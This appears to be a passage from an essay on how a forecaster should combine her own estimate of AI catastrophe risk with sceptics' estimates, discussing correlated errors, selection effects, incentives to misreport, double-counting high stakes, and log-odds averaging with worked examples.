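The specialist and the generalist may each have evidence that the other hasn't considered. The specialist might have seen unpublished test results, while the generalist might know about earlier predictions of disaster that failed. Lewis thinks someone with private evidence should estimate how far it would move the experts if they saw it, and adopt the opinion they would then hold. The best test is to show it to them. He passes on Pablo Stafforini's suggestion that a contrarian and a sceptic could bet on whether reading the contrarian's case would change an expert's mind, with the loser paying the expert's fee. An argument that both sides have discussed at length no longer counts as private evidence, however strong it seems to the person who made it.

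Neither the specialist nor the superforecaster can treat every colleague who agrees with them as independent evidence. The specialist's colleagues may have learned the same arguments from the same few writers, and superforecasters may have learned the same methods and seen one another's forecasts. If the errors of ten equally accurate people have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average of their estimates is slightly less accurate than the average from two such people whose errors are independent.

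People also choose which subjects to study. Suppose only people who already think the risk is above 10 percent become specialists, and study never changes their minds. All specialists would then give estimates above 10 percent, although nothing they had learned supported those estimates. Tournaments are selective too, because people become superforecasters by doing well on questions where predicting little change often earns a good score. Researchers could compare people's beliefs before they entered a field with their beliefs now. Beckstead uses this kind of evidence about religion, where in his experience believers become atheists much more often than the reverse.

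Finally, people may have reasons to say something the evidence doesn't support. Wei Dai, commenting on *Common sense as a prior*, describes how film studios chose Blu-ray partly for its copy protection, which one analyst expected to last ten years. Somebody broke it a month after the first discs using it came out. Dai suspects that most professional cryptographers thought such systems were hopeless, but that the consultants who sold this one had no reason to say so. He suggests asking whether you would have heard from the consultants if the system had been easy to break.

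The forecaster can ask the same question about AI. Would specialists whose salaries depend on the risk being serious tell her if it were 1 percent? Would AI company employees, or generalists afraid of looking foolish, tell her if it were 20 percent? She should also ask which answer she would find more awkward to give among her own friends.

These tests might justify a weight of 0.6 or 0.7, at least on part of the question, for someone with relevant results that others haven't seen. A weight of 0.9 implies that the others' typical error is three times hers, and nobody has a record of judging AI catastrophe that could show so large a difference. If she can't find any difference that would persuade a neutral person, she should give the two sides equal weight. The generalist should do the same, which means raising his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent.

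### Should high stakes change the estimate?

When the forecaster decides what to do, she already multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by how bad it would be. If she also keeps her estimate near 20 percent because underestimating the danger would be much worse than overestimating it, she counts the badness of a catastrophe twice. The sceptics would make the same kind of mistake if they lowered their estimate because precautions are expensive.

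High stakes can still justify acting on a low probability. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of catastrophe, and its downsides are as bad as a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. It is worth adopting if the risk is above 2 percent. A forecaster who gives her own view a weight of at least 0.5 should support it under either rule, so she doesn't need to settle the exact weight. Now suppose a harsher precaution also halves the risk, but its downsides are as bad as a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. It is worth adopting only if the risk is above 8 percent. At equal weight, she should support it if she averages the probabilities and oppose it if she averages the log-odds.

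Sometimes it is better to wait before acting on an estimate. One suggestion in the discussion under *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* is that people who discount speculative conclusions may be choosing to put off acting until better evidence arrives, rather than judging the conclusions less likely. Lewis similarly argues that it may be wise to wait a while after your credence changes before making a large, irreversible decision such as a change of career. Waiting makes less sense when little evidence is on its way and the danger may arrive first. The forecaster could hold an estimate of 5 to 10 percent, support cheap precautions now, and ask for stronger evidence before supporting expensive ones.

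If a minister asks her for advice, she should give both her own estimate and her combined figure, and explain how she got from one to the other. If she gives him only the combined figure of 4.8 percent, and he averages its log-odds with those of the sceptics' 1 percent, he will get 2.2 percent. He will then have given her judgment a quarter of the weight when he meant to give it half.
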